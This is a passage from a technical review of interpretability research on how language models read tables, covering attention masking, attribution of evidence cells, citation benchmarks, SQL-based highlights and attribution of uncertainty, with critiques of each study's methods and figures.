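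The effect of blocking the last quarter depended on the model family. TAMA, a Llama model with further training on tables, lost 58.8 points from blocking the first quarter, 56.3 from the second and only 6.5 from the last. The other two Llama-based models also lost little from blocking the last quarter, while the two Qwen-based models lost heavily whichever quarter was blocked.

The experiment supports the claim that the models need access to the table in the first half of their layers. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the three-phase pattern is "functionally essential" to the answers. Because the experiment blocked the whole table, it can't show that scanning every cell or focusing on the relevant ones is necessary. A direct test of the focus phase would block only the focused cells in the middle layers and compare the loss with that from blocking the same number of other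 cells.

Besides preventing a scan, early blocking may damage the model's representation of the table. As described, it covers attention to all table tokens, which would include attention from one table token to another. The model could then not combine the digits of "2015" into a year or connect cells with their headers.

The table's value-weighted contribution is largest near the last layers, yet removing it there does little harm to the Llama models' answers. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that late layers amplify information instead of retrieving it, but if amplification were important for the answer, removing it should do more harm. A simpler reading is that a large value-weighted contribution doesn't always mean that the answer depends on it.

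Other results from the same study suggest why the families differ. The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state after each layer into predictions of the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, these predictions began to overlap with the final ones at layer 25 of 32, around the start of the last quarter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap also began at layer 25, but that model has only 28 layers, so layer 25 is in the middle of the last quarter. Late blocking would therefore interrupt Qwen before its answer had formed.

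The position of retrieval heads, a small set of attention heads that copy relevant information from the prompt into the output, fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the 32 strongest retrieval heads in each model, which earlier research had identified, with the heads that contribute most on table questions. The two groups largely overlapped, including in models with further training on tables. The retrieval heads cluster in layers 19 to 27 in Qwen2.5-7B, but in layers 14 to 15 and 26 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama may thus have copied the information for its answer by the middle of the network, while Qwen still depends on the table near the end.

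The overlap suggests that models process tables with the same heads they use for other text. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of heatmaps, with no estimate of how much overlap would occur by chance. Disabling the retrieval heads, and then an equal number of randomly chosen heads, would be a stronger test.

*How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (2026) uses activation patching to study how models locate a cell. In this method, researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another and see how the output changes. The paper finds three stages, which it calls semantic binding, coordinate localisation and information extraction. In the second stage, models keep track of columns by counting delimiters, the separators between cells.

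Attention to a pipe or bracket may therefore be useful. This gives some support to one of the two explanations for the high separator scores in Llama's heatmap of the drama festival table, that they came from working out rows and columns. It also makes entropy harder to use, since a layer that counts separators has to spread its attention over many tokens.

### How well attention predicts errors

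Wang and colleagues also asked whether attention in the focused layers predicts errors. For 200 lookup questions, they identified the 20 cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15. These cells matched the model's response in 53.0% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Those figures are hard to judge without a baseline for chance. Twenty cells picked at random would include any given cell 40% of the time in a table of 50 cells, but only 10% of the time in a table of 200. The choice of layers may also have put Qwen at a disadvantage, because its retrieval heads are mostly in layers 19 to 27.

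When the top 20 cells included the correct one, Llama answered correctly in 65.6% of cases and Qwen in 71.2%. Among wrong answers, the correct cell was missing from the top 20 in 52.8% of cases for Llama and 74.4% for Qwen. The paper suggests that attention could help detect errors.

A detector would flag an answer whenever the correct cell is missing from the top 20. To judge it, one also needs to know how often it flags correct answers, which depends on the models' overall accuracy on the 200 questions. The paper doesn't give this figure. If it equals their average accuracy on all four benchmarks, about 57% for Llama and 62% for Qwen, the 200 answers divide roughly as follows:

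| | Llama, right | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cell in the top 20 | 77 | 41 | 48 | 19 |
| Correct cell missing | 37 | 45 | 76 | 57 |

Under this assumption, the detector would flag 82 of Llama's answers, of which 45 are wrong, and 133 of Qwen's, most of which would be correct. The AUROC would be about 0.60 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen, not much better than guessing.

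The detector would be even weaker if the models did better on these questions than on average, which is likely, because lookups are usually easier. If Llama's overall accuracy on these questions were 65.6%, the same as when it attended to the correct cell, attention would give no information about errors. The same would be true for Qwen at 71.2%.

The detector also has a practical problem. It requires the correct cell as input, and someone who knew that cell could usually just check the answer. A usable version would have to rely on something else, such as whether the model's answer appears among the cells it attended to.

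Deleting the parts of a table that receive little attention, which the paper also suggests as a way to save computation, could often remove the correct cell. By the estimate above, keeping only the top 20 cells would remove it for about 40% of the questions with Llama and two-thirds with Qwen.

### Table format

When Wang and colleagues converted the tables from Markdown to HTML, entropy rose considerably in the early layers. They suggest that HTML's many tags spread attention over more tokens and make it harder to focus on specific cells.

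Part of the rise in entropy may come from the longer text. Entropy over n tokens has a maximum of log₂ n, reached when attention is perfectly even. At the token ratio found in *TeleTables*, a table with 1,000 tokens in Markdown would have about 1,700 in HTML, which would raise the entropy of perfectly even attention from 10.0 to 10.8 bits. Summing the attention within each cell and computing entropy over cells would remove most of this effect.

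The change of format had little effect on accuracy. When the five models tested in both formats answered directly, their accuracy differed between formats by at most about 2 points, and three did slightly better with HTML. The largest gap overall was 4 points in favour of Markdown, for Llama-3.1-8B when it reasoned before answering. Higher entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of worse answers, although Bhandari and colleagues found that higher entropy accompanied worse answers when they rearranged tables.

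The order in which cells are written can matter far more than the notation. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 256-cell tables either row by row or column by column, with each header next to its column's values. They tested three small models on simple lookups. Writing row by row was better by 42 to 54 points for tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, while writing column by column was better by 35 to 59 points for tables with 4 rows and 64 columns.

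Qwen2.5-Coder-3B mostly got the column wrong in wide tables written row by row, and the row wrong in tall tables written column by column. With the wide tables, it gave a value from the correct row in 69.0% of cases but from the correct column in only 4.0%. With the tall tables, it gave a value from the correct column in 77.0% of cases and from the correct row in 7.0%.

Ma and colleagues did not measure attention, but their tables would be a good test of whether it reflects how a model finds a cell. If it does, attention should fall on the correct row and the wrong column when the model makes the first kind of error. Entropy alone would not show where attention falls.

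### Left-to-right and bidirectional attention

All the models in Wang and colleagues' masking test process text from left to right. *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with bidirectional ones, in which every token can draw on earlier and later tokens. A cell's tokens can therefore draw on the rows below it and on a question that comes after the table.

Two of the three bidirectional models, LLaDA-8B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, are diffusion language models, which start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps. LLaDA was trained this way from the start, whereas DiffuLLaMA was converted from Llama 2, a left-to-right model. The third, ModernBERT, is much smaller and was trained to fill in hidden tokens.

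The comparison uses 1,600 tables from eight benchmarks. Each cell is labelled according to whether the question depends on it. People labelled 100 tables from scratch, then GPT-5 labelled the rest using those as examples, and people reviewed its labels. An AUROC for each table measures how well attention distinguishes the relevant cells from the others.

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether these results depend on row order. They ran 50 questions from each benchmark with the original table and four shuffled versions, moving the labels with their rows. The standard deviation of the five AUROCs measures how much the match with the labels varies with row order.

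| Model | Reading direction | AUROC | Standard deviation across row orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | left to right | 0.623 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | left to right | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | both, after conversion | 0.639 | 0.123 |
| LLaDA-8B | both | 0.677 | 0.074 |
| ModernBERT | both | 0.569 | 0.046 |

LLaDA's attention matched the labels best, especially in tables where fewer than 10% of the cells were relevant. But its advantage over Qwen3-VL was modest, about 0.05. On TAT-QA, LLaDA scored lower than Qwen3-VL (0.544 against 0.583).

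AUROC for the same table varied widely with row order. The highest and lowest of the five values differed by an average of 0.31 for Qwen3-VL and 0.21 for LLaDA. An attention heatmap from a single row order can therefore look good or bad largely by chance, which is another reason to average over several orders.

Stability is useful only if the scores are also informative. ModernBERT was the most stable model but had the lowest AUROC. A method that ranked cells by text length would be perfectly stable under shuffling but would not show how the model answers.

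Kwok and colleagues conclude that stable attention requires bidirectional training from the start, because DiffuLLaMA also attends in both directions but was no more stable than Qwen3-VL. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the models also differ in their training data, age and, in ModernBERT's case, size. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in the direction of attention used in training.

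The layers used could also affect the comparison. The paper's error-checking system reads attention from the last four layers of Qwen3-VL, but Wang and colleagues found that attention is most focused in the middle layers. If the comparison also used the last layers, it may underestimate how well left-to-right models find the relevant cells.

### Using attention to check a model's steps

Kwok and colleagues built their system, TABALIGN, on these results. LLaDA first writes a plan in which each step names the cells it needs. Qwen3-VL then carries out the plan, and a checking component scores each step by the share of table attention that falls on the named cells:

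R = Σ꜀ a꜀m꜀ / Σ꜀ a꜀

Here a꜀ is the attention to cell c, and m꜀ is 1 if the plan lists that cell and 0 otherwise. The model receives the score before its next step.

In one example, Qwen3-VL had to find a company's total liabilities and equity "as reported". It used the rows marked "as adjusted" instead and got 60,513. The number was plausible, and the step received the maximum score on a measure based on its content. But only 0.068 of the attention fell on the "as reported" cells. The system flagged the step because of this low attention score and then found the correct figure, 62,740.

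Kwok and colleagues tested whether R tracks the relevant cells or only how much a model concentrates its attention on a few cells. When they replaced the labelled cells with equally many random ones on 20 questions, Qwen3-VL's R fell from 0.119 to 0.079 and LLaDA's from 0.152 to 0.082, so R does track the relevant cells. Even so, those cells received only about 12% of Qwen3-VL's attention to the table. DiffuLLaMA had the highest share, at 0.246, but LLaDA had the better AUROC on the full set, so the choice of measure can change which model seems to attend best.

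The attention score gave an average accuracy of 81.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for a score based on word overlap with the question. Both used the same left-to-right planner and the same model to carry out the steps. The paper also lists 70.0% for a version with no score, but this is not a fair baseline because its results are the same as those of Qwen3-VL working alone on all five benchmarks where both figures are available. The rise from 70.0% to 81.9% therefore includes the benefit of planning.

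TABALIGN uses only attention to the table's text, because Kwok and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL gave no attention to images of tables just before answering. In 30 examples, attention from the last prompt token to the image was exactly zero in all 36 layers. This is surprising, since *TABQAWORLD*, which has the same lead author, shows that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention is more sharply focused on the relevant entries in an image than in text.

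An exact zero is also suspicious. Softmax gives every available token some weight, and the weights of hundreds of image tokens are unlikely to all round to zero in every layer. The paper's checks confirm that the image was in the prompt and that the weights added up to one, but both would still be true if the software had accidentally hidden the image tokens from the last token. Testing the measurement on a model known to attend to images would help detect such an error.

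Kwok and colleagues call attention a proxy for whether a step uses the right evidence, not a complete causal explanation. They propose removing or replacing the cells named in the plan and measuring how the answers change, but have not yet done so. The accuracy gain shows that the attention score is useful feedback, but the score could be useful even if the model's answers depended partly on other cells.

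## Whether highlighted cells match the evidence

Kwok and colleagues compared attention with evidence cells labelled mostly by GPT-5. CiteBench, a benchmark that Anvekar and colleagues built alongside TraceBack, uses gold cells marked by people to test both computed attribution scores and cell citations. A third kind of highlight comes from systems that answer by running database queries, because software can record which cells a query used. Scores, citations and query records all appear as coloured cells in a table, but they are evidence of different things.

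### Gold cells in CiteBench

CiteBench contains about 1,500 examples from three datasets. ToTTo and FetaQA use Wikipedia tables, and AITQA uses tables from airlines' annual reports. Annotators linked each phrase of an answer to the cells that support it, including cells needed only for the reasoning. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on 250 examples was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Because the annotators sometimes disagreed, some of a method's apparent errors will be matters of judgement.

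Anvekar and colleagues made new labels because they found many mistakes in the existing ones. They inspected 500 examples per dataset and report error rates of 21.7% for ToTTo and 55.3% for FetaQA. One FetaQA question asks in which films Pooja Ramachandran played Cathy. The old labels mark the two correct films but also *Pizza*, which came out the same year but in which she played someone else. Neither percentage can be a share of 500 examples (21.7% of 500 is 108.5), so the rates may be based on something else, such as cells. Even so, results that rely on the old FetaQA labels should be treated with caution.

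### TraceBack and the wind-power example

TraceBack is a system of five language-model agents that finds the evidence for an answer. Anvekar and colleagues explain it with a small table of energy sources:

| Energy source | Scalability | Efficiency (%) | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 4 | 15–20 | 30–50 |
| Wind power | 5 | 30–45 | 20–40 |
| Hydropower | 3 | 70–90 | 40–70 |
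| Geothermal | 2 | over 90 | 50–80 |

The question is which source is most efficient among those that cost at most 50 per megawatt-hour and have a scalability of at least 3. The answer is wind power, with an efficiency of 30–45%.

1. The first agent chooses the relevant columns. It has to keep cost and scalability, although neither appears in the answer.
2. The second writes a database query to remove irrelevant rows, which leaves solar and wind.
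3. The third splits the question into smaller ones about cost, scalability and efficiency.
4. The fourth lists the cells needed to answer each smaller question.
5. The fifth combines these lists and matches the cells to phrases in the answer.

Removing rows makes the later steps easier but can also remove evidence. For example, hydropower is more efficient than wind and loses only because of its cost. Someone checking the answer would want to see that cost, but the last three agents no longer have the hydropower row.

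TraceBack also receives the correct answer along with the question, so it looks for cells that justify a known answer.

### Computed scores against gold cells

Anvekar and colleagues measure precision, the share of highlighted cells that are gold cells, and recall, the share of gold cells that are highlighted. If S′ is the set of highlighted cells and S the set of gold cells, then

precision = |S′ ∩ S| / |S′|

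recall = |S′ ∩ S| / |S|

Suppose the gold cells are the four in the wind row, and a method highlights "Wind power", its efficiency and hydropower's efficiency. Two of the three highlighted cells are correct, so precision is 67%. Recall is 50%, because the method highlighted two of the four gold cells. The same formulas work for whole rows and columns. Here the highlighted cells fall in the wind and hydropower rows, so row precision is 50% and row recall is 100%.

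The table shows precision followed by recall, in percent. For few-shot prompting, GPT-4o received some worked examples and named the cells directly. For retrieval, a smaller model picked the ten rows most similar to the question and answer, and GPT-4o chose cells from those rows. For Inseq, the researchers pooled gradient and attention scores from Qwen3-30B-A3B within each cell.

| Level | Method | ToTTo | FetaQA | AITQA |
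|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | Few-shot prompting | 17.3 / 12.8 | 34.4 / 30.1 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| Row | Retrieval | 43.4 / 39.1 | 57.0 / 55.4 | 66.8 / 68.1 |
| Row | Inseq | 37.5 / 74.5 | 56.4 / 84.7 | 31.2 / 97.6 |
| Row | TraceBack | 71.2 / 80.4 | 94.3 / 93.4 | 96.7 / 97.1 |
| Column | Few-shot prompting | 92.7 / 76.4 | 95.8 / 67.3 | 47.5 / 94.3 |
| Column | Retrieval | 90.5 / 85.9 | 94.7 / 84.8 | 46.7 / 97.1 |
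| Column | Inseq | 73.1 / 74.1 | 82.6 / 65.5 | 34.7 / 100.0 |
| Column | TraceBack | 91.5 / 77.6 | 96.4 / 83.1 | 54.1 / 98.1 |
| Cell | Few-shot prompting | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| Cell | Retrieval | 39.8 / 37.0 | 52.1 / 46.2 | 32.0 / 66.7 |
| Cell | Inseq | 42.7 / 53.8 | 56.5 / 44.2 | 19.2 / 97.1 |
| Cell | TraceBack | 74.2 / 67.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 95.2 |

TraceBack matched the gold cells best overall. Inseq did about as well as retrieval with GPT-4o on the two Wikipedia datasets. On AITQA, Inseq found nearly all the gold cells but also highlighted many others. Based on recall divided by precision, it highlighted roughly five cells for each gold cell on AITQA, but only 0.8 on FetaQA.

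Attribution gives every cell a score, so the Inseq figures depend on the cut-off the researchers chose for counting a cell as highlighted. The paper doesn't state this cut-off or the rule for merging token scores. A stricter cut-off might have improved precision on AITQA without lowering recall much. AUROC would have avoided the need for a cut-off, since it measures only how well the scores rank the cells.

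The comparison is also complicated because the methods used different models. A smaller version of TraceBack that runs on Qwen2.5-7B helps to show, in part, how much the model matters. Its cell precision was 73.8% on ToTTo, 75.4% on FetaQA and 73.7% on AITQA, well above Inseq's, although Inseq used a larger model. Its recall was lower on all three, at 39.6%, 42.3% and 80.6%. So GPT-4o is not the only reason for TraceBack's higher precision, but it may explain part of TraceBack's lead in recall.

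Pruning the table did not always help TraceBack. Without pruning, its cell precision on AITQA rose from 52.4% to 86.3%, while recall fell by only about 2 points. Anvekar and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but it is the largest change in their ablation tests, which remove one component at a time.

On AITQA, few-shot prompting found 94.3% of the gold columns but only 4.3% of the gold rows. GPT-4o may have numbered the rows differently from the labels, for example by counting the header as a row. Two examples in the paper use different numbering. In one, wind power is in the second row below the header, which is numbered row 1. In the other, the old FetaQA labels count the second film as row 2. A similar mismatch in the few-shot baseline would make nearly every row wrong, even when GPT-4o had found the right cell.

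Results from FairScore, the paper's automatic metric, fit this explanation. FairScore converts the cited cells and the answer into short factual statements and uses a language model to match them, so it needs no gold coordinates. On ToTTo, few-shot prompting had a precision of 30.8% under FairScore and Inseq had 16.9%, whereas Inseq scored far higher than few-shot prompting against the gold cells. This reversal contradicts Anvekar and colleagues' claim that FairScore preserves the ranking of the methods. Either FairScore is unreliable for weaker methods or the gold-cell comparison is unfair to few-shot prompting.

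Even with perfect coordinates, agreement with gold cells measures plausibility. Qwen may have used some of the extra cells that Inseq highlighted, in which case the low precision would accurately reflect the model's behavior. An attribution method tuned to match the gold cells would hide the model's use of those extra cells.

### Citing cells for a known answer

*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested cell citation separately from question answering. Open models that can read both text and images received a table, a question and its correct answer, and had to cite the cells that support the answer using spreadsheet coordinates such as "=B3". The 200 tables come from HiTab, where headers often have several levels.

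These are average accuracies, in percent, for four models with about 4 billion parameters each, under three styles of prompt:

| Format | Question answering | Cell citation | Correct row | Correct column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 55.1 | 25.6 | 71.6 | 30.0 |
| JSON | 55.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 26.2 |
| Image | 48.7 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 44.2 |

Alqurnawi and colleagues conclude that answering a question and citing the evidence are separate abilities. The gap between the two is large, but the averages don't show how often a model cited the wrong cell for a question it could answer. Measuring that would require comparing the two results question by question.

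Larger models cited cells much better, except in JSON. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen3-VL-32B reached 59.0% for Markdown and 70.1% for images, but 1.0% for JSON. The averages for 4-billion-parameter models are therefore a poor guide to how well stronger models can cite cells in Markdown or images.

When tables were in Markdown, models found the right row more than twice as often as the right column. This is consistent with serialisation splitting up columns, and Ma and colleagues saw a small model make the same kind of error in wide tables.

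The exact size of the gap is uncertain because some of the figures conflict. With worked examples in the prompt, InternVL3.5-4B cited the right cell in 52.6% of image cases but the right column in only 16.4%, even though any citation of the right cell also identifies the right column. The conflict may arise because the cell measure counts an answer as correct if any cited cell is right, while the column measure penalises extra cells. The model's low F1 score in this condition (0.136), which combines precision and recall, suggests that it cited many extra cells.

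The higher citation accuracy for images may also depend on the task. When Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct for the row and column of a given cell, it did slightly better with text.

### Does the JSON result reflect coordinate counting?

Citation accuracy was below 1% in JSON because row accuracy fell sharply. The models answered questions from JSON as well as they did from Markdown and chose the right column almost as often, so the low score does not necessarily mean they failed completely to find the evidence. If they had found rows in JSON as often as in Markdown, and row and column errors were independent, citation accuracy would have been about 19%.

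Counting rows differently could have this effect. In a spreadsheet of the metro table from the first section, the header is row 1, so Belmont's station count is in cell C3. In JSON, the header is usually not a separate row, and Belmont is the second record. A model that counts records would answer C2, which is the right column but the wrong row. HiTab's multi-level headers could shift the count further.

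*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that counting conventions can have effects this large. Models received a cell's value and had to give its row and column. With images of tables, GPT-5.2 got both right in only about 3% of cases. Scoring each coordinate separately raised its score by 42 points, to about 45%. A model that nearly always got exactly one coordinate right would score close to 50%.

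On another task, finding the table's first data cell, accuracy was 83.8 points higher for GPT-5.2 and 94.8 points higher for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview when the prompt stated that numbering starts at 0 and excludes the header. When models had to locate a given value, the same instructions improved four open models by 18 to 24 points but GPT-5.2 by only 1.4, so numbering conventions don't explain every coordinate error. Ahsan and colleagues did not test JSON.

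Models seem to keep track of position in other formats. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found features inside a language model that respond to particular row and column numbers in Markdown tables. Similar features may or may not work for JSON, where the rows are records.

Alqurnawi and colleagues added explicit row and column labels to every table in VITAB-A, which complicates the counting explanation because the models should not have needed to count. If the JSON tables included those labels, a model could have copied the row number next to the answer it had received. Near-zero accuracy would then suggest that the labels didn't match the gold coordinates or that the models ignored them.

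Counting or scoring is therefore the more likely cause of most of the collapse, though the published results can't confirm it. The saved answers could be checked for a constant shift in row numbers. A new test could also ask for the row's name and the column's header instead of coordinates. This would show whether a model had found "Belmont, Stations" even if it would have called the cell C2.

### Confidence in a citation

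Alqurnawi and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence indicates if its citation is correct. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the cited coordinates, compared with those for other cells. For stated confidence, they had the model reread its citation and choose one of six levels, from very certain (1) to very uncertain (0).

They then compute an alignment score, which is 1 minus the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy). A perfect alignment score is 1.

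| Format | Internal confidence | Its alignment | Stated confidence | Its alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 73.9% | 0.56 | 65.3% | 0.58 |
| JSON | 56.5% | 0.60 | 49.4% | 0.62 |
| Image | 71.2% | 0.60 | 81.3% | 0.50 |

These scores are worse than they look. A model that always reported 50% confidence would be off by 0.5 every time and have an alignment of 0.75, whether or not its citations were correct. All of the averages are below 0.75, mainly because the models were overconfident.

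The table also shows why alignment is hard to compare across formats. JSON has the best alignment for stated confidence, even though its citations were nearly always wrong, because the models were less confident there. Reporting zero confidence every time would have given an alignment of about 0.99 for JSON. The scores show poor calibration, but they don't measure whether correct citations tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, as AUROC would.

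### Training a model to cite

In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six small models to cite cells while they reason. The models first learned to copy the format of 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, in which each reasoning step lists the coordinates of the cells it cites. They then generated eight attempts at each question, and training favoured the attempts with the highest reward. The reward combined answer accuracy, valid coordinates, a small number of cells per step, and a support score.

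The support score is another language model's estimate of the probability that a reasoning step follows from the values of its cited cells. It averaged 0.224 after the first stage and 0.826 after the second. The score is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, which is what Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call it, because it compares two pieces of the answering model's output and doesn't test which cells that model used.

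The gain may also overstate the improvement, because the same scoring model provided the training reward and the final evaluation. The trained models wrote the reasoning steps as well as the citations, so they could raise the score by making simpler claims that restate a cell. Their outputs did become shorter, and some models eventually wrote only a single step. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge the circularity and propose a human evaluation.

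Two models trained without the support reward still cited real cells, but their support scores fell to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and 0.031 for Llama 8B, and the paper calls these citations "essentially random". Their answers were about as good as with the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's answer score rose from 0.619 to 0.635, and Llama's fell from 0.647 to 0.638. A model can therefore answer just as well when its citations have little to do with its reasoning steps.

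The paper also concludes that models must cite cells during reasoning instead of afterwards. When the untrained models answered first and cited later, only 12.7% of their outputs had the required format. Most failures were empty or wrongly formatted replies, so the test is weak evidence of whether the models could find the cells. The small models in VITAB-A had some success citing cells afterwards in a much simpler format.

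### Highlights from executed queries

A database query leaves a more direct record. Plan-of-SQLs, the system in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, uses a language model to break a question into simple steps in plain English and convert each step into a command in SQL, the standard database language. Ordinary software then runs the commands in order.

Take the claim that the Kentucky Wildcats kept the opposing team scoreless in four games in 1947. The table lists ten games, in which the opponents scored 14, 0, 7, 0, 0, 6, 13, 6, 0 and 13 points. Plan-of-SQLs checks the claim in three steps:

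| Step | Rows left |
|---|---|
| Sort the games by the opponents' points | 10 |
| Keep the games where the opponents scored 0 | 4 |
| Return TRUE if four rows remain | – |

Before each command, the software adds a hidden column with the original row numbers. The numbers that remain afterwards show which rows the command selected. The software finds the columns by searching the command's text for their names. It then colours the selected rows and columns yellow, and the cells that meet a condition (here, the four zeros) green.

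Two earlier systems, DATER and Chain-of-Table, let a language model pick rows for the same claim. Both picked the four scoreless games and also game 3, in which the opponents scored 7 points. A language model then gave the final answer, which was correctly TRUE for both systems. But their highlights included a row that contradicts the claim, and someone who counted the highlighted games would have reached the wrong answer. Plan-of-SQLs gets its answer by running the commands on the highlighted data.

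However, a cell that a command used may not have affected the answer. Sorting the games uses all ten scores but doesn't change the count. Deleting the sorting step would show this, but the highlights don't.

*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) points out that different queries can also produce the same highlights. Selecting games with fewer than 6 points would mark the same four games as selecting those with 0, though only the second condition means "scoreless". The 2018 system therefore showed a description of the query next to the coloured table. Plan-of-SQLs likewise shows its steps in plain English alongside the table, and leaves out the SQL, which tended to overwhelm participants in user studies.

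### Whether query highlights help people check answers

In one study, 32 computer science students predicted a system's output from its explanation, giving about 200 responses for each of four systems. They were right 93.0% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs, 86.5% with DATER, 84.3% with Chain-of-Table and 83.7% with a system that showed only a single SQL command.

The lead over DATER is about twice its standard error if responses are independent. But each participant answered at least ten questions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The task also favours explanations that show the whole calculation, because a reader can follow the steps to the output without judging whether the steps are right.

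Three GPT models also judged the four explanations for clarity, coherence and helpfulness, and on average ranked Plan-of-SQLs first. They predicted its outputs correctly in 82% to 85% of cases, compared with 77% to 80% for the next-best system.

A harder task was to decide whether the system's answer was correct. On TabFact, the three GPT judges were right in 72% to 77% of cases for Plan-of-SQLs, and less often for the other systems. But Plan-of-SQLs is right on 78% to 83% of TabFact claims, depending on the language model it uses. If the test items were typical, a judge who accepted every answer would have done better than all three GPT judges.

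On WikiTableQuestions, the explanations seem more useful. The judges were right in 72% to 74% of cases, while Plan-of-SQLs answers only 55% to 59% of those questions correctly. DATER's explanations gave similar results with two of the three judges, so the advantage may not come from SQL.

With GPT-4o-mini, bad plans caused 95.4% of the system's errors on TabFact and 75.5% on WikiTableQuestions. A typical bad plan omits a condition, such as when it checks a golfer's country but not the name. The highlights then accurately show an incomplete check, and the reader has to notice the missing condition.

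The remaining errors occurred when a command failed and a language model answered the question directly. This fallback handled 3.2% of TabFact claims and 13.6% of WikiTableQuestions questions, and got some of them right. No complete chain of commands leads to any of its answers.

When the commands do run, the row highlights record the calculation exactly, but they omit the cells the language model read while writing the plan. The Wildcats table has a column of team names called "opponent" and a column of points called "opponents". The model had to choose the second, and may have done so because it saw numbers there or because the column came right after "wildcats_points". To find out, researchers could change the column's values or position and see whether the model still writes the same condition, or compute attribution scores for the word "opponents" in the plan.

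## How well uncertainty in table answers can be detected

Highlighted cells can help a reader check an answer, but they don't show how likely the answer is to be wrong. A model's own probabilities might, which is why the 2025 heatmap study displayed log-probabilities beside its attribution scores. For detecting uncertainty, attribution is worth the extra work only if it reveals uncertainty that the probabilities miss, or shows where in the table the uncertainty comes from.

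Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, say a good confidence score should be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It should also rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A model that is right 76% of the time and always reports 76% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

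### What gradients add to a probability

Suppose a model has to choose between "8" and "65" as the answer to the metro question, and treat each as a single token. Let z be the lead of "8" over "65" in the raw scores that the model computes before softmax. With only two options, the probability of "8" is the sigmoid function of z:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Its logarithm is log p = −log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has the slope

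d(log p)/dz = e⁻ᶻ / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) = 1 − p

By the chain rule, the Input x Gradient score of an input number x, with log p as the target, is

x × ∂(log p)/∂x = (1 − p) × x × ∂z/∂x

The factor 1 − p is the same for every cell in the table. It is 0.4 at p = 0.6 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so with everything else equal, the scores for the confident answer are 40 times smaller.

Small raw scores can therefore be a sign of confidence, but p is a better one, because the size of the scores also depends on ∂z/∂x, the sensitivity of the lead to each input, which varies from table to table. Anyone who can compute the gradient can also read p from the output.

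Many heatmaps hide even this weak signal. Software may divide the scores in each example by the largest one to use the full range of colours. If two cells contribute 2 and 1 to the lead, their scores are 0.8 and 0.4 at p = 0.6, and 0.02 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Division turns both pairs into 1 and 0.5, so the two heatmaps look the same.

### Making entropy the target

Attribution could still help explain uncertainty if the scores are computed for the uncertainty itself. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, computed such scores for the entropy of image classifiers' predictions. When one classifier was unsure whether a photograph showed a dog or a cat, the scores highlighted a leash and a human hand. For a table, they might highlight two columns that could both be the "revenue" in the question.

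With two options and natural logarithms, the entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

dH/dz = −z × p(1 − p)

| p | Slope of log p | Entropy | Slope of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
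| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

At p = 0.5 the lead is zero and entropy is at its peak, so a very small change in either direction hardly alters the entropy, and its slope is zero. Input x Gradient therefore gives every cell a score of zero when the model is most uncertain. The same problem occurs with more than two options, because the slope of the entropy with respect to the raw score of option i is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H), which is zero for every option when all are equally likely.

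For a two-way choice away from the peak, the entropy score of every input is −z × p(1 − p) times the same x × ∂z/∂x as before. The entropy heatmap is therefore the ordinary heatmap for the more likely answer with the signs reversed, and it can add information only when there are at least three options.

When two answers are tied, Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores are more useful than entropy scores because they can directly target z, the lead of one answer over the other. If one cell adds 2 to the lead of "8" and another subtracts 2, the entropy scores are all zero, but the contrastive scores show that the two cells have opposite effects.

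### Ways around the blank map

Perez and colleagues found that applying standard methods such as Integrated Gradients directly to entropy worked poorly. One possible reason is the use of an ordinary baseline, such as an empty table. The model may be as unsure about the empty table as about the real one, in which case the entropy scores add up to zero by completeness. For an image classifier, their own method searches for a similar image that the model assigns to the same class with near certainty and uses it as the baseline. The scores then add up to nearly all of the uncertainty.

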